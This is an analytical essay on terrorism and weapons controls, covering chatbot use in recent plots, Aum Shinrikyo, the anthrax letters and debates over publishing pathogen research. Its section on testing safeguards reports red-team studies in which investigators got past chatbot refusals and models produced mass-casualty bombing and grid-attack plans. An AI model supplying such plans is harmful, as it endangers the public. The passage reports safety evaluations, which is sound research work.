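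Other attackers avoided notice by having people they knew buy ingredients for them. Before the Manchester bombing, which killed 22 people, the bomber and his brother had friends and relatives order some of the chemicals. The EU's older, weaker rules were in force at the time. Purchase records can still help after an attack. In Lyon, online orders helped French police identify the suspect within days.

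The effect of the stricter rules is uncertain. The Commission consulted the public between March and June 2025 as part of an evaluation, and was still working on its findings that November. The rules have not ended bombings. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, most completed terrorist attacks in recent years have been arson and bombings by separatists, mainly in Corsica, and by left-wing and anarchist groups. Jihadists, however, now mostly use knives or vehicles. This may be because explosives have become hard to make unnoticed, or because these attackers, many of them young men acting alone, prefer a weapon that needs no preparation. If the controls do push some attackers from bombs to knives, they save lives even when they don't prevent an attack.

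### The American gap

The United States has no equivalent for most purchases by the public. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register the buyers and sellers of one fertiliser that bombers had used. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not brought them into force a decade later.

Its main programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered industrial sites instead. The standards, also dating from 2007, required about 3,200 plants and warehouses to secure their dangerous chemicals and check staff against a list of suspected terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked the bill and the legal authority expired. Congress had still not restored it two years later. The lapse makes it easier to steal chemicals or take a job near them, but it did not affect ordinary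 shoppers, whom the programme never covered.

The watch on ingredients did not stop the purchases behind a bombing in California in May 2025. Guy Bartkus blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four others. According to federal prosecutors, a man he knew in another state had shipped him large amounts of the main ingredient. Prosecutors also said Bartkus had asked an AI chatbot about explosives.

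### Plots with a chatbot

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, adapt its advice to what the user has at home and explain why something went wrong. This matters a great deal if it makes home-made bombs more likely to work, but much less if attackers merely ask a chatbot what they would otherwise have typed into a search engine.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), in *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 over an alleged plan to attack a school. A wider tally by the charity Tech Against Terrorism, cited in its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), includes more than 30 public cases linked to over 70 deaths. These lists show that attackers use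 chatbots, but more than a billion other people do too, and it would be almost unusual for a plotter in 2026 never to have used one. The chatbots did not necessarily cause the deaths in these cases.

Some of the attackers needed little technical help. In January 2025 a serving special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the answers contained only information already public on the internet. In Finland a few months later, a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates after working on his plan and manifesto with a chatbot for months. He didn't need a chatbot to learn how to use a knife. If it made a difference, it was probably by giving him a way to keep discussing the idea,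 which would have made him more likely to try rather than more likely to succeed.

The deadliest bombing among the prominent cases was near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. A car bomb killed at least 11 people, and India's National Investigation Agency has since charged 13, including the dead bomber, according to IANS's *NIA chargesheets 3 more accused in Red Fort car explosion case* (2026). One of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, allegedly learned about explosive devices and rockets from YouTube and ChatGPT. The agency calls this the "democratisation of terror technology", as quoted in The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026). The case has not yet been tried, and a court accepted the charges only in August 2026, according to Singh's *Red Fort blast* (2026).

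The other allegations suggest that the group could have managed without a chatbot. Several of the accused were doctors, and IANS reports that members ran a secret workshop at a university. *Red Fort blast accused's device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA* (Kumar, 2026) reports that investigators also recovered written manuals on explosives. According to Singh, the agency says the group developed its explosives by trial and error. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) links Wani's questions to ChatGPT with rockets and explosive mixtures, but the press accounts of the charges do not trace the car bomb itself to a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT may have saved Wani some time, but the group's people, workshop and books look more important.

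The plot also counts against the watch on ingredients. The group used commercially available chemicals and had gathered tonnes of explosive material before the police found it. The investigation began with threatening posters in Srinagar and camera footage of the men who put them up, not with a shopkeeper's report. The arrests that followed probably prevented something worse, but The Week (2026) reports that the bomber had not settled on a date and allegedly panicked when the police began arresting his associates. When the police find a plot late, arrests can prompt the members who are still free to attack.

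Organised groups can get more from the same advice than a lone bomber can, because they can test it and carry on after a fatal mistake. ICCT describes interviews by a Cambridge researcher with Boko Haram militants in Nigeria, who said they used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful. But following advice still takes skill. The Decoder reports from the same research that one faction asked AI how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump.

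### Testing the safeguards

Cases like these show what attackers asked, but rarely what they would have done without an answer. To test the models directly, Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 of them almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity and published the results in July 2026. The models refused 57% of the requests outright. About a third of the responses (32%, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

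The models were more careful about explosives than about most other weapons, and refused around 80% of those requests. That rate overstates the protection, because a refused user can try another model. If five models each refused 80% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would comply is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real models tend to refuse the same things, so the true figure is probably lower, but users can also ask the same model again. An answer that graders consider usable may still fail when a novice tries it, and nobody in this test had to build a device. Tech Against Terrorism also offers to help AI companies with their safety testing, which gives it some interest in finding a problem, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the results. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models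 had failed the organisation's test.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, reached a similar result with fewer models and more persistence. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes secret tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electricity grid. Every chatbot's safeguards at some point refused requests, deleted material or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past all of them with common methods. They then did research, watched the sites and interviewed experts to check the plans, and judged them feasible.

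GAO said the information "wasn't new", but each chatbot assembled it into a plan in less than 12 hours, where the work would otherwise take weeks or months. So the chatbots did more than a search engine, which returns pages and leaves the user to find the right ones and fit them together. In *The Progressive* case of 1979, Judge Warren thought that Howard Morland had needed skill to do that. A chatbot now supplies some of that skill, both to people who lack it and to people who could have managed alone. It is unknown whether a chatbot would have turned any real failure into a success. A better test would give some volunteers a chatbot and others a search engine, use harmless materials in place of explosives, and compare how far each group got.

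Saving a plotter several weeks also makes police work harder, because in that time the plotter may boast to a friend, ask a question in a forum that an officer is reading, or lose interest. Many would-be bombers have come to the attention of the police because they asked an informant to teach them. Someone who learns from a chatbot does not need a human teacher, and 842(p) is hard to apply to the exchange, since a company that offers the same service to everyone neither intends a bombing nor normally knows of one. AI companies monitor conversations and report some users, but nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

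Someone with perfect instructions for making an explosive still has to buy the chemicals, and for a beginner who has told nobody about his plans, that purchase may be the only step that another person sees. Ingredient controls become more valuable as chatbots make the other steps quicker and more private, and the lack of controls in American shops is a more serious weakness than it was when the instructions were only in books.

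## Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

By August 1994 Japanese police had learned that an affiliate of a religious sect, Aum Shinrikyo, had bought chemicals suitable for making the nerve agent sarin. This was the kind of lead that ingredient controls are meant to produce, but nobody stopped the sect, and in March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, who had the material at work and did not need to buy it. The sect and the sender both tried to avoid capture, so they presumably feared punishment, but not enough to deter them.

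### Money, recruits and aims

Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He predicted an apocalypse and taught at first that his followers could avert it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

The best evidence about the sect's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, puts the Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Operation of the Aum* (1995) gives estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia. Its companion statement, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*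 (1995), puts the sect's original assets at $1 billion. The recruits included chemists and doctors. Leaders bought a Russian military helicopter and land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium, and several members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine.

Asahara seems to have turned to mass violence after the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. In 1989 its members had already murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and then Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

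Those murders probably weakened the threat of punishment. Japan has the death penalty and mostly uses it on people who have killed more than once. In Becker's model, the threat of punishment deters a further crime only to the extent that the crime would add to the punishment the offender already expects. For a man who already faces hanging, it would add almost nothing. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve followers in 2018. Bleek points out that about a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes in person, so they could not leave without risking prosecution.

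### Why the biological programme failed

In 1990 and again in 1993, the sect tried to spread what it believed to be a deadly toxin and anthrax. Its targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, these attempts harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

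Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the sect never had a dangerous strain of either microbe. Some members planned to solve this with genetic engineering. They could read the relevant science, but Bleek thinks the work was almost certainly beyond them. The man in charge had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig told an audience at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

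The sect's organisation also made it hard to learn from failure. Members tested the toxin on mice, which stayed healthy, and then sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. Global Security Newswire reports that the leaders ran the projects themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. A colleague in an ordinary laboratory would have asked why the mice were still alive, but few in Aum would have wanted to ask, because members had killed people for wanting to leave.

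Fear of the police hampered the sect's weapons programme. Bleek presumes that members avoided ordering microbes from official collections because investigators could have traced the order, and so had to rely on poorer sources. In late 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, which set the programme back by a year or more.

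Asahara concluded from these failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Chemical weapons suited the sect's recruits much better. Danzig said that a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions, and the sect could buy its equipment and materials openly. Fox News' *Study* quotes the team's rule of thumb that conventional bombs take days to make, chemical weapons take weeks, biological weapons take months and nuclear weapons take years. Aum took much longer than weeks, so the rule is more useful for ranking the weapons than for predicting when a plot will be ready.

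On 27 June 1994 Aum members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. The judges survived, but seven other people died soon afterwards, an eighth died in 2008, and more than 600 were injured. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on trains converging on Kasumigaseki, the station that serves Japan's ministries and police headquarters.

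Counts of the victims in Tokyo differ. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, with the injury figure based on people who received compensation. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives 14 dead, including a woman who died in 2020, and more than 6,000 injured. Olson (1999) counted just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment. Many of the others must have been only mildly affected, or frightened.

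The two attacks together killed 22 people, as many as the home-made bomb in Manchester in 2017, which two brothers made with chemicals that friends and relatives helped them buy. Aum had spent years and a fortune to kill that many. Chemical experts told the Senate staff that a better batch of sarin, released more effectively, could easily have killed tens of thousands. That would have required everything else to go to plan, which seldom happened for Aum.

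### What neighbours, journalists and police knew

The sect was not at all discreet. The table combines accounts from the Asahi Shimbun, the Senate staff and Bleek. It also draws on an article by Schreiber (2026) about whether the authorities could have stopped the Tokyo attack, and on *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a book by Takashi Kakimi, who directed criminal investigations at Japan's National Police Agency at the time of the attacks.

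| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | The Sakamoto family vanishes, and an Aum badge turns up in their home | Police do not establish the sect's guilt until 1995 |
| Summer 1993 | Tokyo residents complain of a stench from an Aum building | Police take samples but leave them untested until after the subway attack |
| April 1994 | Lawyers report that Asahara has been preaching about sarin | Police do not start watching the sect |
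| July 1994 | Fumes spread from Aum's compound in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo | The sect refuses to let the police in, and they go away |
| August 1994 | Police learn about the chemical purchases | Investigators continue quietly and do not search the sect's buildings |
| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory finds traces of sarin in soil near the compound | Officials plan a search, then decide on 15 December that it is premature |
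| 1 January 1995 | The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reports the traces on its front page | Another eleven weeks pass without a search |

The Matsumoto police had meanwhile suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, the man who first reported the gas. His wife was the victim who died in 2008.

Police were reluctant to treat complaints from families as crimes, partly because Aum was a religion. Japan's pre-war government had persecuted religious groups, the post-war constitution protects them, and Aum had been a registered religious corporation since 1989. When members drugged and abducted an innkeeper in March 1994, the authorities took no action because he was with his daughter, who belonged to the sect. Schreiber counts more than 60 lawsuits that Aum brought against its critics within 18 months of its registration, and says that some reporters who investigated the sect were physically attacked.

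Kakimi's account adds more mundane reasons for the delay. Each prefecture in Japan has its own police force, and only three rural or suburban ones had cases against Aum. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid, but they could not join without a crime in Tokyo to investigate. Officials also feared that officers would die if they entered a sarin plant without protective clothing, which they had to borrow from the military. In January 1995 an earthquake destroyed much of Kobe and took up officials' attention. These difficulties were real, but a government that believed its own laboratory's findings could have solved most of them in weeks.

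Japan passed a law in 1999 that lets the authorities monitor groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. Some of the lawyers who had fought Aum for years opposed it. They argued that kidnapping, fraud and murder were already illegal, and that the police had only needed to enforce the law against a religious group as they would against anyone else. The record mostly supports them. The sermons and the evidence of sarin were unusual, but the disappearance of the Sakamoto family in 1989 and the abduction of the innkeeper in 1994 had already given police ordinary crimes to investigate.

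### The raid that came two days late

Members of the sect abducted and killed Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary office employee, in Tokyo on 28 February 1995, which finally brought in the Tokyo police. On 17 March officials effectively agreed to raid the sect's buildings on the 22nd.

Aum had several ways of learning about the planned raid. On 16 March a weekly magazine had reported that police were preparing a major raid, though it predicted only that this would happen by early May. The Tokyo police had received protective gear from the military that month, and the review of Kakimi's book says that six members of the sect were serving in the force. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned of the likely raid on 18 March and ordered the attack. The Ministry of Justice also says that he meant to prevent the raid. The raid went ahead on schedule,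 two days after the attack.

As with the Red Fort plot in Delhi, the attack seems to have come sooner because the police were closing in. Asahara attacked because he expected to be arrested, whereas a suicidal gunman might be indifferent to arrest. The certainty of punishment can therefore be dangerous when the offender still has a weapon and a few days to use it.

The police still had good reason to act against the sect. Aum had already used sarin once and, if left alone, would probably have used it again with more time to prepare. Earlier attention had also weakened it. According to the Senate staff, the sect dismantled the vehicle it had used in Matsumoto after the fumes of July 1994 brought the police to its gate, and it got rid of its sarin after the *Yomiuri* report, so it had to make more in a hurry, and that batch was poor. Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun that he regretted the indecision.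 An unannounced raid in November or December would have been risky for the officers, but it would have given the sect much less warning.

Police arrested nearly 400 members in the following months, but those still at large tried twice more, in May and July 1995, to release poison gas in Tokyo stations. Both attempts failed.

### The anthrax letters

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 people who developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November 2001, five of whom died. The letters were addressed to news organisations and two senators, but the dead included two postal workers and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

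The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at an Army laboratory. He endured public suspicion until the government agreed in 2008 to a settlement with him worth about $5.8 million, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) devotes a section to clearing him. By 2008 investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland and had helped the FBI examine the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. When the Justice Department (2010) closed the case, it said that he had acted alone. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the department's finding that the anthrax came from a batch of spores that Ivins had created and maintained.

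No court tested that conclusion. The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and agreed that the spores in the letters resembled those in Ivins's flask. But the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains that the data did not rule out other sources, and that investigators had not fully explored whether the similarities could have arisen independently. The committee also wanted further review of samples from an unnamed overseas site, some of which had given inconsistent signs of the same strain. Alice Gast, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated".

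The Justice Department replied that the case had never rested on science alone, and pointed to more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches. That is a fair answer to the committee, which did not examine the other evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt. But it does not settle whether he was guilty, because the other evidence was circumstantial and more than a hundred other people had had access to the flask. There is a stronger case that the anthrax came from someone with laboratory access, since researchers used the strain. The main reason to doubt this is the overseas samples.

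If the FBI is right that Ivins mailed the letters, secrecy could not have prevented the attack. He had worked with anthrax for more than twenty years and had written some of the literature that a censor would have wanted to withhold. Ingredient controls would not have helped either, because he already had the skill, the material, and the government's permission to use both.

The threat of punishment may have failed to deter the sender of the anthrax letters for a simpler reason than in Aum's case. The sender mailed them anonymously, with a false return address, and evidently hoped to get away with it. In Becker's terms, the sender thought *p*, the probability of conviction, was small. This was not a foolish estimate, since the FBI took almost seven years to get close to charging anyone. Better methods of tracing microbes might deter such a person, but not someone who did not mind being identified.

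### Screening people with access

The obvious way to guard against insider attacks is to check the people who have access to dangerous agents. A 2002 law required the FBI to vet everyone who wanted access to the most dangerous microbes and toxins, mainly by searching criminal, immigration and similar records. The Army introduced a stricter programme for its own laboratories, with medical reviews and drug tests. Since 2012, federal rules have also required any laboratory that holds the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards.

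A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that read Ivins's medical records reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him and that the Army had failed to look into it. The panel's finding makes screening sound easier than it is, because the panel already knew whom it was looking for. In 2009, the government's advisory board on biosecurity had warned that there was little evidence that screening programmes identify dangerous people, and that heavy checks could drive good scientists out of the field.

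If 10,000 people have access and one of them is dangerous, a check that catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly excludes 1% of the others would have an 80% chance of excluding the attacker and would turn away about a hundred innocent scientists. These numbers are invented. The example of Bostrom's freedom tags, by comparison, produced a million innocent suspects for each attacker. Screening is more tolerable because it covers so few people and because the worst that usually happens to them is losing a job. It stays tolerable only while few people have both the skill and the material. The American government weakened this condition when it responded to the letters with a large increase in biodefence spending, which gave many more people access to dangerous microbes.

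### Can anyone buy the missing skill?

The number of people who could do what the sender of the letters did depends on tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the need for such knowledge is a lasting obstacle. Living organisms behave differently from one laboratory to the next, so written procedures leave out much of what matters. She also stressed organisation, because skill spreads when people work together for years and talk freely about what went wrong, whereas a secret programme keeps its people apart. Even the Soviet Union had to send experienced staff as well as documents when it moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan.

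Aum fits her argument well. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had also found that the programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated people. The anthrax letters fit only half of her argument. If Ivins sent them, he had the practical skill but didn't need an organisation to carry out the attack, because a legitimate one had already trained and equipped him.

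Her critics reply that technology lets people buy what once required skill. DNA sequencing, once done by specialists, is now a mail-order service. Companies also make DNA to order, and kits and robots do tasks that used to require training. Fox News reports Danzig's view that synthetic biology and smaller chemical equipment have raised the risk from small groups. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether AI models can guide novices through laboratory work.

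Both sides could be right about different steps. Bleek describes the obstacles Aum faced in getting a dangerous strain, growing it, avoiding infection and spreading it. Suppose a group has an even chance of getting past each of these four obstacles. Its chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A product that removes one obstacle doubles this to 12.5%, and products that remove three raise it to 50%. Companies sell kits for steps common in legitimate research, so the steps specific to weapons will probably stay hard the longest. A beginner with a kit may also not know what to do when it fails. But any single remaining obstacle would protect much less than all four together.

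Persistence can also raise a group's chance of success. Danzig compared these groups to players of Russian roulette, who may pull the trigger many times before they reach a loaded chamber. At a 6% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would give about a 46% chance of at least one success. But Aum's attempts were not independent. If it never had a dangerous strain, it could have kept spraying for another ten years without hurting anyone. The sect lacked someone who could tell it what it was doing wrong, which an expert or a good enough AI model could do.

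### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger of catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They note that knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only thing holding terrorists back, and that money, organisation and the move from plan to action have mattered more. They ask how AI might change each factor. They judge it likely that both attempts and successes will increase as AI agents improve, partly because plotters who ask an AI for help avoid the risk of asking an informant. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, because attackers must still get materials and use them undetected. Their ratings follow a British intelligence scale on which "likely" means roughly 55–75%, and give only the chance that a factor rises at all.

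Kempkey and colleagues also expect fighters who learn their skills in wars to raise the success rate, because they bring home practical skills that would have been useful to Aum and that can't be learned from downloaded material.

In Aum's case, the three factors affected one another. The Matsumoto attack was partly a trial run, so it raised the chance that the next attempt would succeed. Police pressure then prompted the Tokyo attack but also made it less deadly. An estimate that changes one factor and holds the other two fixed would miss both effects.

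The attempt rate is the hardest of the three to estimate, because there have been so few attempts. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted after Aum that a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would happen within five or ten years, but none occurred in that time. In 2011, Bleek knew of only two efforts by non-state groups or individuals to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters.

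No such group or individual is known to have killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack. If such attacks happened at random at a rate of one per decade, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e^(−3.1), or about 4.5%. The record therefore makes a rate much above one per decade implausible, but it is consistent with one per thirty years. It also comes almost entirely from a time when attackers could not ask an AI model why a test on mice had failed.

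## Pathogen research and made-to-order DNA

Aum Shinrikyo probably never had a dangerous strain of anthrax, but a group that wanted a virus today might not need a sample. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus using its published genetic sequence and DNA that anyone could buy. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, meant the work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing" (quoted in Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

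Scientists and journals can withhold dangerous sequences and methods, and companies that make DNA can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. Withholding information has mostly failed so far. Companies have been inconsistent in refusing to supply dangerous DNA, but governments have much more room to improve this control.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups of scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, and the American government funded both. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. The virus seldom infects people, but more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections had died.

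The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, read both papers before publication. In December 2011 it asked the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never asked for this before, and it could not compel anyone. The editors were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them. No such system existed, and there was no easy way to restrict unclassified research under American law.

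In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), made up largely of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board had also heard that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and by then it knew that redaction was unworkable.

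The Dutch government had meanwhile decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal required an export licence because the manuscript counted as weapons-related technology. He applied under protest and got one within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right.

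As with *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb, the dispute delayed publication by about six months and gave the work enormous publicity. The board also started too late, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and everyone in the field already knew that the experiment had worked. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since, but that is weak evidence that publication was wise, because very few people have tried to make biological weapons of any kind.

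### Horsepox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, officially keep the virus. In 2016 David Evans of the University of Alberta told a WHO committee that his team had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is not thought to be dangerous to people. The news became public in July 2017. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

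Epstein and colleagues explain that biologists had thought a virus of this family was too large and awkward to build. Many molecular biologists could follow the published protocol, and the same strategy would probably work for smallpox.

Evans and his supporters argued that horsepox might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, and a company that hoped to sell one had paid for the work. They also thought that somebody was bound to synthesize the virus soon, and that governments would not take the possibility seriously until they saw it done. Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, replied that safer vaccines already existed and that Evans could have asked for a stored sample of natural horsepox.

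Alerting governments is a much better reason for announcing the result than for publishing the method. Officials had been warned by July 2017 at the latest, and the paper that followed six months later mainly added instructions. The warning led the American government and the DNA industry to start reconsidering how suppliers check orders. But the announcement also did some harm, because skilled people learned from it that the work could be done, much as they had from the news of Hiroshima.

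### The unilateralist's curse

Scientists who publish such work usually mean well, though most of their colleagues may think it too risky. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why the information tends to come out anyway. They imagine researchers who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the discovery is soon widely known.

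Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, that *n* groups could each publish it, and that each has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one reveals the secret is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In effect, the group most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. Much the same happens when one journal rejects a paper and its authors send it to another.

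Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can reason that its decision matters only if all the others have held back, which suggests that it may be too optimistic. They can also defer to a vote or to an institution. In the example, requiring two groups to favour publication would reduce the chance of a mistake from 64% to 26%, and requiring three would reduce it to less than 8%.

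The same rules also suppress good work that most people undervalue. Suppose a result should be published, but each of the 20 groups has only a 30% chance of recognising its value. If each group decides for itself, at least one will almost certainly publish. If a majority has to agree, the chance of publication falls below 2%. Bostrom and his co-authors recognise the reverse of their problem, in which any one person can block something worthwhile. A board on which every member has a veto would be an example.

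The formula also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and share the same enthusiasms tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of a leak is lower than 64%, but consulting one another is also less useful. Holding a vote also requires sharing the information with the voters, a problem Leo Szilard faced in 1939.

### What to withhold

The strongest case for restriction is that having a virus's sequence is now close to having the virus. Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that security rules built to keep dangerous microbes locked up are poorly suited to guarding information about them. Once that information is published, nobody can recall it. They recommended assessing, before an experiment begins, how much its result would help attackers compared with defenders, and then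 releasing the result in whatever way most favours defenders.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), he said that thousands of skilled people can already make infectious viruses from public sequences and commercial DNA. If so, a scientist who shows convincingly that a virus could cause a pandemic gives all of them the means to make a weapon, whatever the purpose of the research. Esvelt therefore criticised the American aid agency's long search for such viruses in wildlife, which began in 2009. He wants an independent board of scientists, security analysts and members of the public to decide when sharing a sequence is too dangerous. He says he would have more confidence in the decision to publish the sequence of the 1918 flu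 virus in 2005 if such a board had made it, but he does not say that the board would have stopped publication.

Defenders of openness can point to Covid-19. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's sequence in January 2020. Surveillance also depends on published research, because health officials need to know which mutations to look for. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In 2013 Californian researchers reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its sequence, believing that existing antitoxins worked poorly against it. Other laboratories later found that a standard antitoxin neutralised it, and they would probably have found this sooner with earlier access to the sequence.

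These arguments concern somewhat different viruses. When a virus is already infecting people, attackers gain little from its sequence and vaccine makers need it urgently. An extinct virus, or one that exists only in a laboratory, threatens nobody until somebody makes it, so the sequence helps attackers more and the defensive benefit is speculative. H5N1 is a hard case because it was already circulating in birds, but not in the version that spread between ferrets.

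American policy has recently moved towards stopping the riskiest research before it produces anything to publish. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of a new White House policy, lists seven kinds of experiment that the government will no longer fund, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily and those that revive an extinct one. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy by saying that some research is too risky to pursue at all.

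This avoids the problem that the advisory board could not solve in 2012, but the drawbacks of prevention also come earlier. About half of 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. The policy also covers only federally funded research.

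Some AI developers show similar restraint by leaving virus data out of a model's training. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in its 2024 *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that others can train an open-weight model on the missing data.

### How a company checks an order

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can enter its sequence on a company's website and receive the molecule by post. The company can screen both the customer and the sequence. It confirms the customer's identity, checks government lists of people and organisations it may not supply, and looks for warning signs, such as an odd payment method or a purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. Software then compares the sequence with databases of known organisms. If the closest match is a dangerous pathogen or toxin, an expert reviews the order and accepts it, refuses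 it or asks the customer for more information. American companies can also report suspicious orders to the FBI.

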